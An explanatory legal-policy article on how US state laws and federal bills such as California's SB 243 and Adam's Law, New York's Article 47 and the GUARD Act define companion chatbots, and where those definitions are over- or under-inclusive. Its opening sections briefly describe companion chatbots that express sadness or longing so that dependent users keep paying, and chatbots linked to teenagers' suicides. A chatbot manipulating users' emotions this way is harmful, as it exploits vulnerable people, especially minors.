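# How laws define companion and emotionally responsive chatbots, and where the definitions fail

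## What a definition of a companion chatbot has to decide

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that its users treat as a friend, partner or confidant. It usually runs on a large language model, as general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do, and it talks with people in text, by voice or through an animated figure. Some companies sell companionship openly. Replika's homepage advertises an AI "always ready to chat when you need an empathetic friend" (reproduced in Berrick and Gray, 2025, *Concepts in AI Governance*). Character.AI lets people invent characters and hold long conversations with them. Other users find a confidant in a chatbot built for homework or office work.

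Since 2025 a growing number of American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and each law has to define which chatbots it covers. The everyday meaning of the term works poorly in a statute because it depends on how users come to treat a product, and an operator (the person or company legally responsible for making the chatbot available to users) has to know before launch whether the duties apply. So legislators look for something they can check in the system, its conversations or its advertising that tends to go with the bond they are worried about.

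### The features that make a chatbot feel like a companion

Berrick and Gray work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance. They distinguish a chatbot's personality (its human-like traits) from its personalization (how it adapts to a particular user). This distinction helps sort the four features that matter most for these laws.

A persona is the clearest example of personality. It can be just a name and a tone of voice, or a full backstory with opinions and a family history. Laughing at the user's joke or saying "uhm" before a difficult answer adds to the effect. Expressing feelings goes further. Berrick and Gray describe systems that express sadness when a user has not confided in them for some time, and others that express a wish for the connection to continue, which can keep a dependent user paying for a subscription.

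Memory is a form of personalization. A chatbot that stores past conversations can bring up last week's quarrel or exam on its own, and Berrick and Gray warn that this can give users the false impression that the system understands and cares for them. Unprompted messages draw on both personalization and personality. A message asking how an interview went, for example, can seem to come from someone who had been thinking about it. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, identifies unprompted personal or emotional questions as a feature that distinguishes companions from conventional chatbots.

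General assistants have the same features, for commercial reasons. An assistant is more useful if a user can pick up a project where it stopped, and companies know that tailored, likeable systems hold people's attention for longer. By mid-2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT drew on a user's recent conversations and offered nine voices, each described as having its own character. Google let Gemini users write their own personas, and suggested a running coach that would be "positive, upbeat and motivating". Meta had released 28 AI characters with backstories in 2023. Even where a company promotes no companion, a user can often make one with a few lines of instruction. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observes in *A view from DC* that people often use all-purpose services like ChatGPT in companion-like ways. A definition based only on features will therefore have trouble distinguishing companion chatbots from general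 assistants.

### The deaths and lawsuits behind the laws

The deaths of three teenagers shaped the American debate. Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in November 2023 after using chatbots on Character.AI. Her family later found that the bots had drawn her into sexual conversations and that she had confided in another bot about severe mental health problems. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) recounts all three cases. Character.AI settled with the first two families in January 2026, while the Raine family's suit against OpenAI was still open in September.

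The cases matter for drafting because they involve two kinds of product. Peralta and Setzer were talking to invented characters on a service made for that purpose, while Raine was using a general assistant. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would have applied to the first two cases but not to Raine's.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Setzer's death, a federal court in Florida decided in May 2025 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not stop the claims from going forward, though the company could still raise that defence later. NPR's review of court records found at least 75 lawsuits by September 2026 over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. Kentucky's attorney general was the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State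 Regulation*. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) traces many provisions in state chatbot bills to allegations in these lawsuits, especially the claim that human-like design causes emotional dependency. That analysis, from March 2026, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, roughly half of them specifically about companion chatbots. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) put the year's total at nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

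Far fewer have become law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion laws on 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each added another law since then, in September and October, so there are more statutes but still twelve states. The late-August edition of the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen states because it also includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

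Even the figure of twelve depends on the definition chosen. Five of the states that Tobey and colleagues include (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have laws that cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it behaves like a friend. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), also written by attorneys, puts only four states in its broadest group and leaves out Connecticut. If specialists sort the same statutes differently, operators can expect some trouble working out which laws apply to them.

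### Five kinds of definition

In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted the bills of early 2026 into eleven approaches, three of which concern companion chatbots. The names used here for the approaches follow theirs.

- A capability test turns on what the system is able to do, whatever its maker built it for; California's 2025 law is the model.
- A behaviour test turns on what the system does in conversation, such as remembering users or asking about their feelings, as in New York's 2025 law.
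- An intent test turns on what the developer designed or marketed the system to do, as in the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate.

Their chart covers only American bills and sorts them by how they define a chatbot, so two more approaches need names. A relationship test defines a companion chatbot by the kind of bond the service offers, such as a lasting emotional or romantic one. A feature restriction limits particular outputs or functions in nearly all chatbots, without defining a special class of companions. The consumer group Public Citizen has published a model bill of this second kind, which requires anyone who operates or distributes a generative AI chatbot to keep "restricted human-like AI features" away from minors.

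The choice of test determines what evidence settles a dispute. Under a capability test, a regulator can try the product to see what it can be made to do. A behaviour test requires transcripts, and an intent test requires advertisements, design documents and internal messages, which the company holds. A relationship test requires a judgement about the service as a whole. Feature restrictions avoid the argument over whether a product is a companion, but the listed features can themselves be vague. New York's October 2026 law bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for minors, and Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that it leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

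Any of these definitions can be too broad or too narrow. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers products that do not pose the harm the law addresses. An AI tutor, for example, might remember a pupil's interests and chat encouragingly between exercises. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a definition based on conversational ability may cover such a tool, although companionship is not its main function. The operator would then owe duties that legislators wrote with lonely teenagers and romantic chatbots in mind.

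A definition is under-inclusive when it misses products that pose the harm the law targets. *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, found that all but one of a group of state bills left out chatbots housed within another service. This exclusion could exempt Meta and Google, whose popular chatbots are part of larger platforms, and a child could have the same conversation there without the same protection.

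A statute can cover both too much and too little if its core wording is too broad and its exclusions are too generous. Narrowing the wording to exclude a tutoring chatbot may also exclude a general assistant that a teenager confides in. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the tutor and the assistant can share the same model, memory and friendly manner.

### The order of questions

Whoever has to decide whether a statute applies to a product can work through four questions:

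1. Does the product meet the core test?
2. If so, does an exclusion remove it?
3. Who is the operator?
4. Which users trigger which duties?

It makes sense to start with the core test, because a product that doesn't meet it is outside the law even if no exclusion applies. Most core tests have several parts. If a statute joins three behaviours with "and", a chatbot must show all three to be covered, whereas with "or" one is enough.

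An exclusion takes a product out of a definition it would otherwise meet. All twelve state laws except Hawaii's exclude business uses or narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. Exclusions are harder to apply to products with more than one use. A support bot may also answer general questions and begin to talk about personal matters, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that many bills do not specify whether the exclusion depends on the product's primary purpose. An operator who relies on an exclusion therefore needs to know whether it depends on the product's purpose or on what the product does in a given conversation.

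The operator is usually the business that offers the chatbot to the public, and Eichen and Leong stress that this is true no matter whose model the chatbot uses. A retailer that licenses a model from an AI company and offers it as a chatbot on its own website is responsible for the chatbot's compliance, and cannot assume that the developer has handled it.

The last question is which users the law protects. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Some of the disclosure duties protect every user, and others only minors (Gluck and Fryc 2026, *Common Chatbot Provisions*). Most states add duties for minors, such as blocking sexual content and preventing emotional manipulation. These usually apply once the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, though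 Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate age. California's September 2026 law, known as Adam's Law, is stricter because operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*).

A duty can add a test that isn't in the law's definition. Connecticut forbids operators to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. An operator there has to ask what its chatbot can do even after determining that the law covers it.

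### Five sample products

Applying each definition to the same products makes small differences in wording easier to see. The five products below are invented, but each resembles something on the market.

| Product | What the operator offers | Persona and expressed feelings | Memory | Unprompted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend app | A friend who is always there | A named character that expresses affection and says it missed the user | Keeps details of the user's life | Writes first, often in the evening |
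| Shop's support bot | Help with orders and returns | A first name and a cheerful manner; apologises for delays | Keeps past orders and complaints | Sends delivery updates |
| General assistant with memory | Help with any task | Warm by default; takes on a persona if the user requests one | Draws on earlier conversations | Rarely writes first, but asks follow-up questions |
| Game character | A talking ally in an adventure game | A full backstory; acts out fear, loyalty and grief | Keeps track of what the player did and said | Speaks first, but only inside the game |
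| Wellness app | Mood tracking and exercises against stress | A calm "coach" that expresses sympathy | Keeps a history of the user's moods | Asks each morning how the user slept and feels |

The friend app and the general assistant both have a memory and can have the same persona. They differ most clearly in what their operators advertise. Only the wellness app is built around a daily question about feelings. The game character expresses the strongest emotions of the five, but does so within a story.

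## Defining by capability: California's law and those like it

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, is the model for the capability test. The bill's text, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can address in ordinary language, that adapts its replies to them in a human-like way, and that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (human-like traits) and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

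A product can therefore be a companion chatbot on the day it launches, before anyone has befriended it and whatever its operator advertises.

### What each element leaves open

The first two elements exclude very little. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing, describes older chatbots that lead users through menus or match keywords to stored answers. Those chatbots hardly adapt to what a user writes. Any product built on a large language model takes natural language and adapts to what the user writes, so disputes over whether the definition covers a modern product start with "social needs".

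TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the committee that the phrase was too vague to apply. It asked whether a model playing the interviewer in a mock job interview would meet a user's social needs. Staff answered by citing Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are the drive for belonging that people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. On this view, the definition covers chatbots that take the place of such a relationship and clearly excludes a mock interviewer.

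Committee staff also wrote that a chatbot falls under the bill if it is "designed or used in a way that begins to fulfill those emotional needs". This changes the test, because the statutory definition mentions neither design nor use. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so an operator could cite this passage to argue that the law does not cover a product nobody uses as a friend. A plaintiff would reply that the definition depends on what a chatbot is "capable" of, not on how people use it.

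It is also unclear how much prompting by the user the definition allows. Staff cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had instructed ChatGPT to play an inattentive boyfriend and came to love it, and treated her case as a reason to keep general assistants in the bill. If that is right, a chatbot is capable of whatever a determined user can get it to do. Staff also mentioned research in which people formed emotional connections with bots that took coffee orders. If any emotional connection met a social need, the definition would cover almost every chatbot. Maslow's categories would require something more like friendship, but they appear only in the staff analysis. The statute does not limit "capable" with a word such as "foreseeably" or "ordinarily".

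"Anthropomorphic features" has no definition either, and a first name and a cheerful voice may be enough to qualify. A year later, staff wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. They noted that many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. These traits are ordinary in a general assistant.

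TechNet also asked whether a model counts as able to sustain a relationship merely because it can draw on previous queries. Staff replied that recalling earlier conversations is fundamental to how real relationships develop, which comes close to treating memory as sufficient. A shop's support bot may also remember last month's complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites repeated customer contacts as a case where compliance could depend on a subjective reading.

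The statute doesn't define "interaction". If every message counts, a chatbot could sustain a relationship across multiple interactions in a single long evening. The original law also required a reminder to known minors every three hours during "continuing companion chatbot interactions", which suggests that legislators were thinking of whole sessions.

### Whether "including by" adds conditions or examples

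If the last two features are conditions, a chatbot has to be human-like in manner and able to carry a relationship from one session to the next. If they are examples, a chatbot that lacks one of them can still be a companion chatbot, provided it can meet social needs some other way. A service that plays a devoted partner but deletes everything at the end of each session would be outside the law on the first reading and probably inside it on the second.

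Courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, and other provisions support that reading here. SB 243 excludes a voice device only if, among other things, it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions. That condition would be nearly redundant if every companion chatbot already had to be able to sustain one. Adam's Law, the 2026 statute that borrows the definition, requires operators to turn off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default, but its other duties still apply to that chatbot. A parent can turn the memory back on, so the chatbot is arguably still capable of sustaining a relationship, but legislators plainly didn't expect the law to stop covering a chatbot whenever its memory was off.

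There is a decent argument for the opposite reading. The legislature wrote "including, but not limited to" in the provision on suicide and self-harm, so an operator can argue that the shorter phrase in the definition must have a narrower meaning. But the operator's compliance would then depend on one missing phrase, so it is safer to treat the two features as examples.

### The business exclusion and the word "only"

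SB 243 excludes some video-game characters and stand-alone voice devices. A wider exclusion for business tools covers a bot "used only for" certain kinds of work: serving customers, running the business, technical assistance, research inside the company, or "productivity and analysis related to source information".

The word "only" makes the exclusion narrower than it looks. The core test concerns what a bot can do, but the exclusion depends on what people use it for, which an operator may not learn until after launch. Read literally, a bot that answers thousands of people about parcels could lose the exclusion because one customer comes back every evening to talk about his divorce. A more lenient reading would consider the use the operator provides for and ignore occasional exceptions. Crowell's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, a law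 firm's commentary, also emphasizes "only" and finds room for interpretation once a chatbot is used beyond the listed purposes. Lawyers disagree about how far this brings general assistants, and support bots that drift into other topics, under the law.

The list also omits education, so the operator of an AI tutor has to argue that tutoring is "technical assistance" or fits the phrase about source information. That phrase seems to describe tools that analyse documents a user supplies, but the statute doesn't explain it.

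Of the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues count, only Hawaii's lacks even this imperfect exclusion. Georgia and Oregon have exclusions like California's. A shop with customers in all four states can't rely on such an exclusion in Hawaii, where it must show that its bot falls outside the core definition.

### The friend app and the support bot

Of the five sample products, the friend app is the simplest to classify. Its affectionate persona and its memory give it both features that follow "including by", and friendship is the kind of need that Maslow described. No exclusion applies, so the definition covers the app. The operator's advertising makes no difference, and the app would still be covered if the operator renamed it a journal without changing the software.

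If the shop's support bot answers only questions about orders and returns, it does not meet the definition, even if it has a first name, a cheerful manner and a record of past complaints. The statute treats those features as ways of meeting social needs, and a bot limited to orders and returns meets none. If a court disagreed, the exclusion should still apply, since the bot can be used only for customer service.

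The bot's refusals are therefore the operator's best evidence that the law doesn't cover the bot, since a tester could try for a week to befriend it and fail. Giving the same name and manner to a general model that would chat about anything would weaken both the operator's argument on the core test and its claim to the exclusion.

### How the bill narrowed in 2025

The bill passed with its core definition unchanged from the July 2025 version. The only exclusion in that version was for bots used solely for customer service, and legislators added the exclusions for other business purposes later. TechNet and its allies wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose models altogether, arguing that people are much less likely to mistake them for humans. Committee staff answered that the bill was about emotional dependence, which can develop even when users know they are talking to a machine.

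They cut the duties much further. The July bill would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It also required notices to all users, at the start of each interaction and every three hours, and regular audits by outsiders. The rule on rewards did not survive. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) sets out the amendments of 4 September:

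- The general notice became necessary only where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human.
- The three-hour reminder remained only for users whom the operator knows to be minors.
- Reports by the operators themselves replaced the outside audits.
- Smart speakers and video games received exemptions.

The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) withdrew its support for the bill on 7 September, in a letter to Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author. Its objections included the exemption of games in which chatbots were "already interacting problematically with kids", and protections that depended on an operator's actual knowledge of a child's age. California's pediatricians also withdrew their support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed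 the bill, came to support it. News From The States quotes its view that the amended text avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products".

Legislators ended up with a broad definition and fairly light duties. Industry could accept that combination, even though the definition still covered general assistants.

### Two proposals that drew the line elsewhere

Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, moved their support to Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill's definition, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, borrowed from New York's law and was based on behaviour. It covered a chatbot only if it simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing "all of the following": retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions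 about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

The operator's duty also depended on what the chatbot was capable of. An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of the facts. The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation.

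Newsom vetoed AB 1064 soon after signing SB 243, whose definition was looser. But his objection in the veto message, which appears in an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), was to the restrictions. He thought they could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". An operator could hardly prove that a general model will never flatter a teenager, so the easiest way to comply would have been to bar teenagers from using it.

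A coalition of trade groups led by CCIA (2025) also attacked the definition, warning in a letter that it might in practice cover "effectively all chatbots". That overstates the text, since a chatbot had to show all three behaviours to be covered, but the definition was meant to include general assistants. The legislative analysis cites Adam Raine's version of ChatGPT as an example of a covered product.

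The next attempt bypassed the legislature. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged the rival ballot measures they had been preparing (CalMatters, 2026). The joint *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot word for word and added a second category, the "Covered AI System", meaning publicly available software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" and can give contextually adaptive responses to consumers across multiple interactions.

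Most of the new duties towards children applied to that second category. Its definition left out the phrase about social needs, so it would have covered a general assistant whether or not the assistant could meet those needs. The exclusions were looser, though. One removed any system "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", and expressly applied to companion chatbots too. The operator of a companion app built around a single subject, such as football or faith, might have used it to avoid the new child-safety rules.

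The measure also defined "severe harm" narrowly, as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Critics wrote to lawmakers that this ignored mental and emotional distress, according to LAist. After objections to the text and to making such rules by ballot, the sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used much of the measure's framework in their own bill.

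### Adam's Law: the same words with more depending on them

That bill became Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The law gives "companion chatbot" the meaning "defined in Section 22601", the definition from SB 243. The legislature dropped the ballot measure's wider category and returned to the contested sentence, with all its exclusions. It did broaden the harms covered to include severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm.

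The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) repeals SB 243's rules for known minors and replaces them with much heavier duties, mostly from July 2027. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. For child users, memory and push notifications are off by default, and time is limited to one hour a session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be capable of emotion or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. They must undergo independent audits by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

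Adam's Law has two exclusions of its own. A college or university is not an operator when it offers a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and a company or other body is not one when it offers a chatbot exclusively to its staff or contractors for use at work. These exclusions are easier to apply than SB 243's "used only for", because an operator can control who gets an account before any conversation starts. But they remove only the duties in Adam's Law, so a university whose chatbot meets the definition must still have SB 243's protocol for suicidal thoughts for its students. Schools get no such exclusion, which makes sense in a law about children, so the exclusions don't affect whether a classroom tutor is covered.

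An operator that determines its users' ages and turns children away avoids most of the new duties. It must still describe publicly how it checks ages.

Under a capability test, complying with these restrictions might take a chatbot outside the law. An operator that builds a separate children's version that forgets each session, shows no affection and steers emotional talk towards adults could argue that this version can no longer meet a child's social needs, so Adam's Law doesn't apply to it. A court would probably resist a reading under which obeying the law ends the duty to obey it, but the statute doesn't address the point. A drafter could close the gap by stating that capability means what the system could do without its safeguards.

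The law is named after Adam Raine, who confided in ChatGPT, so it would be strange if it did not cover that product. A court might give the name some weight in a dispute over whether the law covers general assistants, but the name can't change what the definition requires.

### What a mistake costs

Under SB 243, people can sue only if they suffered "injury in fact" as a result of a violation. They can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, along with legal fees and a court order against the operator. Suppose the friend app has 100,000 users in California and no protocol for suicidal thoughts, and 300 users can show that this failure injured them. At one violation each, those 300 could recover at least $300,000 in total, while the other 99,700 would have no claim. An injured user with $250,000 in actual losses would recover that amount instead of $1,000.

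The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, and the total depends heavily on how violations are counted. If a court counted every conversation held without a protocol, and each of the 300 had forty of them, the minimum would rise to $12 million. TechNet warned that private suits would punish trivial faults such as a missed notice. The injury requirement answers much of that complaint, since a plaintiff has to connect the harm to the fault. It also makes the broad definition more tolerable. If the shop's support bot met the definition, the shop would have broken the law by having no protocol, but it would owe no private damages unless that failure hurt someone.

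Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, and the text does not require them to prove an injury. If 2,000 children were affected, a negligent violation could cost $10 million and an intentional one $30 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm and without the $1,000 minimum award. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

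SB 243 still allows private suits over the duties that Adam's Law left in place. An operator that wrongly decides its chatbot can't meet anyone's social needs may therefore face those suits, as well as penalties under Adam's Law for each affected child.

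## Defining by behaviour or intent: New York's 2025 law and the GUARD Act

New York put its companion law on the books in May 2025, five months before California, and drew the category more tightly. Article 47 of the state's General Business Law covers an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), also lists how the system must do this:

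- by retaining information on earlier interactions and on the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage further engagement;
- by asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response;
- by sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins the items, so a chatbot has to do all of these things. One that remembers past conversations and talks at length about a user's marriage, but never asks an unprompted emotional question, is not an "AI companion" in New York. Its operator doesn't need the protocol for suicidal thoughts set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, and doesn't have to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Article 47 has no lesser category for chatbots that meet only part of the definition, so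 an operator can avoid the law entirely by removing one behaviour.

### What each behaviour requires

The statute's criteria of memory and personal conversation exclude few modern products, because general assistants draw on earlier chats and users bring up personal matters themselves. In practice, the distinction between companions and other products depends mainly on whether the system asks emotional questions, and the statute gives little guidance on what counts as one.

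If a student writes that she has failed an exam and the chatbot asks how she is coping, an operator might call the question prompted because it follows her message. But the better reading counts the question, because the law lists "unsolicited" as an alternative to "unprompted", the student didn't ask for the question, and it goes beyond a direct response. The narrower reading would cover only chatbots that bring up a user's feelings without any cue, so it would exclude an affectionate app that waits for the user to speak.

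"Emotion-based" is also hard to apply. "How did the interview go?" is personal, but it asks about an event. Washington's first draft changed the phrase to "personal or emotion-based" questions. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2026) left out the adjective altogether, so a support bot's "Would you like to track another order?" might have counted. Tennessee's senators later replaced the bill with a study of chatbot regulation.

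### Exclusions that look to purpose

Article 47 excludes a system that a business uses solely for customer service, solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, or strictly to give people information about its products and their accounts. The word "solely" raises the same difficulty as California's "used only for".

A looser exclusion covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. Occasional use as a confidant doesn't matter, because the clause depends on the product's main purpose. But the system must be both designed and marketed for one of these purposes, so a virtual partner advertised as a productivity tool would not qualify if the design documents showed a different purpose. Makers of general assistants have an obvious interest in this clause.

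The list has no exclusion for video games, smart speakers or classroom tools, so their operators must argue that the product lacks one of the three behaviours. The customer-service exclusion applies only to a "business entity", a term Article 47 doesn't define. A city government whose chatbot answers questions about rubbish collection may therefore have to rely on the core test. Tennessee's bill avoided that problem by naming government agencies.

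### How other states changed New York's text

Rhode Island's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies the three behaviours and the exclusions almost word for word. But the text in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2026) omits "designed" and covers a system that uses AI "to simulate" a relationship through those behaviours.

That one word could decide a case about a general assistant. If its makers trained it to be helpful and it also learned to ask about feelings, a New York operator could say that nobody designed it to simulate a relationship. In Rhode Island, the attorney general could answer with transcripts of its conversations. The operator might reply that "to simulate" still implies a purpose, but that argument is weaker. Penalties there run up to $15,000 a day.

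Georgia kept the word "designed". CCIA, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto the bill, and its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) called the phrase about simulating a relationship open-ended and subjective. Governor Brian Kemp signed the bill in May 2026. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* adds exclusions for games, voice devices and narrow teaching tools. It also excludes a customer-service chatbot that either doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or isn't designed to elicit emotional attachment, so a shop's bot could remember a customer for ten years and still be excluded if it wasn't designed to elicit attachment.

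Washington began with New York's approach and then abandoned it. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), as introduced, listed the three behaviours, joined by "and". Gluck and Fryc put the bill in their behaviour group in February 2026, which was right for that text. Legislators replaced the three behaviours before the bill passed in March. The final definition, in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the wording as similar to California's.

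Washington's definition is a capability test. It is broader than California's SB 243 in one respect, because it omits the phrase about meeting a user's social needs, which keeps mock interviewers and parcel bots outside the California law. It is also clearer that a chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship, because it joins that ability to the other conditions with "and", whereas California's "including by" leaves room for doubt.

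Legislators also dropped a section that had exempted underlying general-purpose models from the act unless they were offered as companions or behaved like them. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, had asked in February for objective requirements "based on concrete product features". Testing whether a chatbot is "able to sustain a relationship" is much harder than checking a transcript for a question about feelings.

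### The GUARD Act before and after its amendment

An intent test would exclude a product that comes to act as a friend without anyone having planned it. Gluck and Fryc's example of an intent test was the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with nineteen cosponsors from both parties. The bill has since changed so much that it no longer fits that description. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both versions.

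As introduced, the GUARD Act defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or, more loosely, "interpersonal or emotional interaction". Gluck and Fryc describe their intent group as covering systems "designed or marketed" for such purposes, but the bill didn't mention marketing, so advertisements would have counted only as evidence of design.

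The bill paired this definition with a much broader one, "artificial intelligence chatbot", which covered any service that accepts open-ended input and gives responses its developer has not fully predetermined. A service was exempt if it was limited to contextual replies and could not discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. State bills in the same group usually pair the two definitions in the same way. This lets a legislature require disclosures from nearly every chatbot but ban minors only from companions.

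The GUARD Act's intent test was weak because the purposes it listed were too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the bill's definitions could cover nearly any system that generates human-like responses, including customer-service tools and search summaries. Any conversational product could fairly be said to simulate "interpersonal interaction," one of the purposes listed.

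The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the definition. The amended bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in either of two ways. The first is to show persistent affection or attachment towards the user, or to engage in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures. The second is to present a persistent persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

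The GUARD Act's definition no longer includes the word "designed", so it now tests behaviour. This test is much easier to meet than New York's because its alternatives are joined by "or", and a chatbot has to meet only one. The result also depends partly on what the user does. A chatbot that responds kindly to a confession may be engaging in an interaction "involving emotional disclosures", even if it never asked for the confession. It is unclear whether "sustained" applies only to the relationship or also to the emotional interaction. If it applies only to the relationship, a single tearful exchange could be enough.

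The EFF considers the new wording narrower but unclear in borderline cases, and points out that customer-service systems have long been built to recognise frustration and respond with empathy. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that minors would lose chatbots they use as tutors, coaches or therapists.

The amendment also made the definition matter more. The original bill required accounts and age verification for all chatbots, but the amended bill requires them only for companions and raises the maximum fine per violation from $100,000 to $250,000. An operator that wrongly concludes its product is not a companion would therefore fail to check any user's age.

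### Where the federal bills stand, and what the states have enacted

The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May and was still waiting for a floor vote at the end of June. In late October the Associated Press described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

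The SAFE Bots Act has gone further and has a simpler scope. Representative Houchin's bill would put duties on providers of chatbots in general when the user is a minor, so nobody would need to establish whether a product was a companion. PolicySoup's *SAFE BOTs Act* summarises the bill's target as consumer-facing chatbots. Providers would have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system and offer crisis resources to a minor who raises suicidal thoughts.

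The House passed it on 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117, as part of the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety measures (Pillsbury, 2026). The package then went to the Senate, where a committee advanced four child-safety proposals of its own in August, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

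No state has enacted the intent test in the form Gluck and Fryc described. In February they found bills of this type in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida. Hawaii passed a chatbot law, but from a different bill, and none of the other four has a companion law. Oklahoma came closest with House Bill 3544, which defined a "social AI companion" by its core function, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The bill passed its first chamber unanimously but had not become law when the legislature adjourned in May, according to UnGovr.

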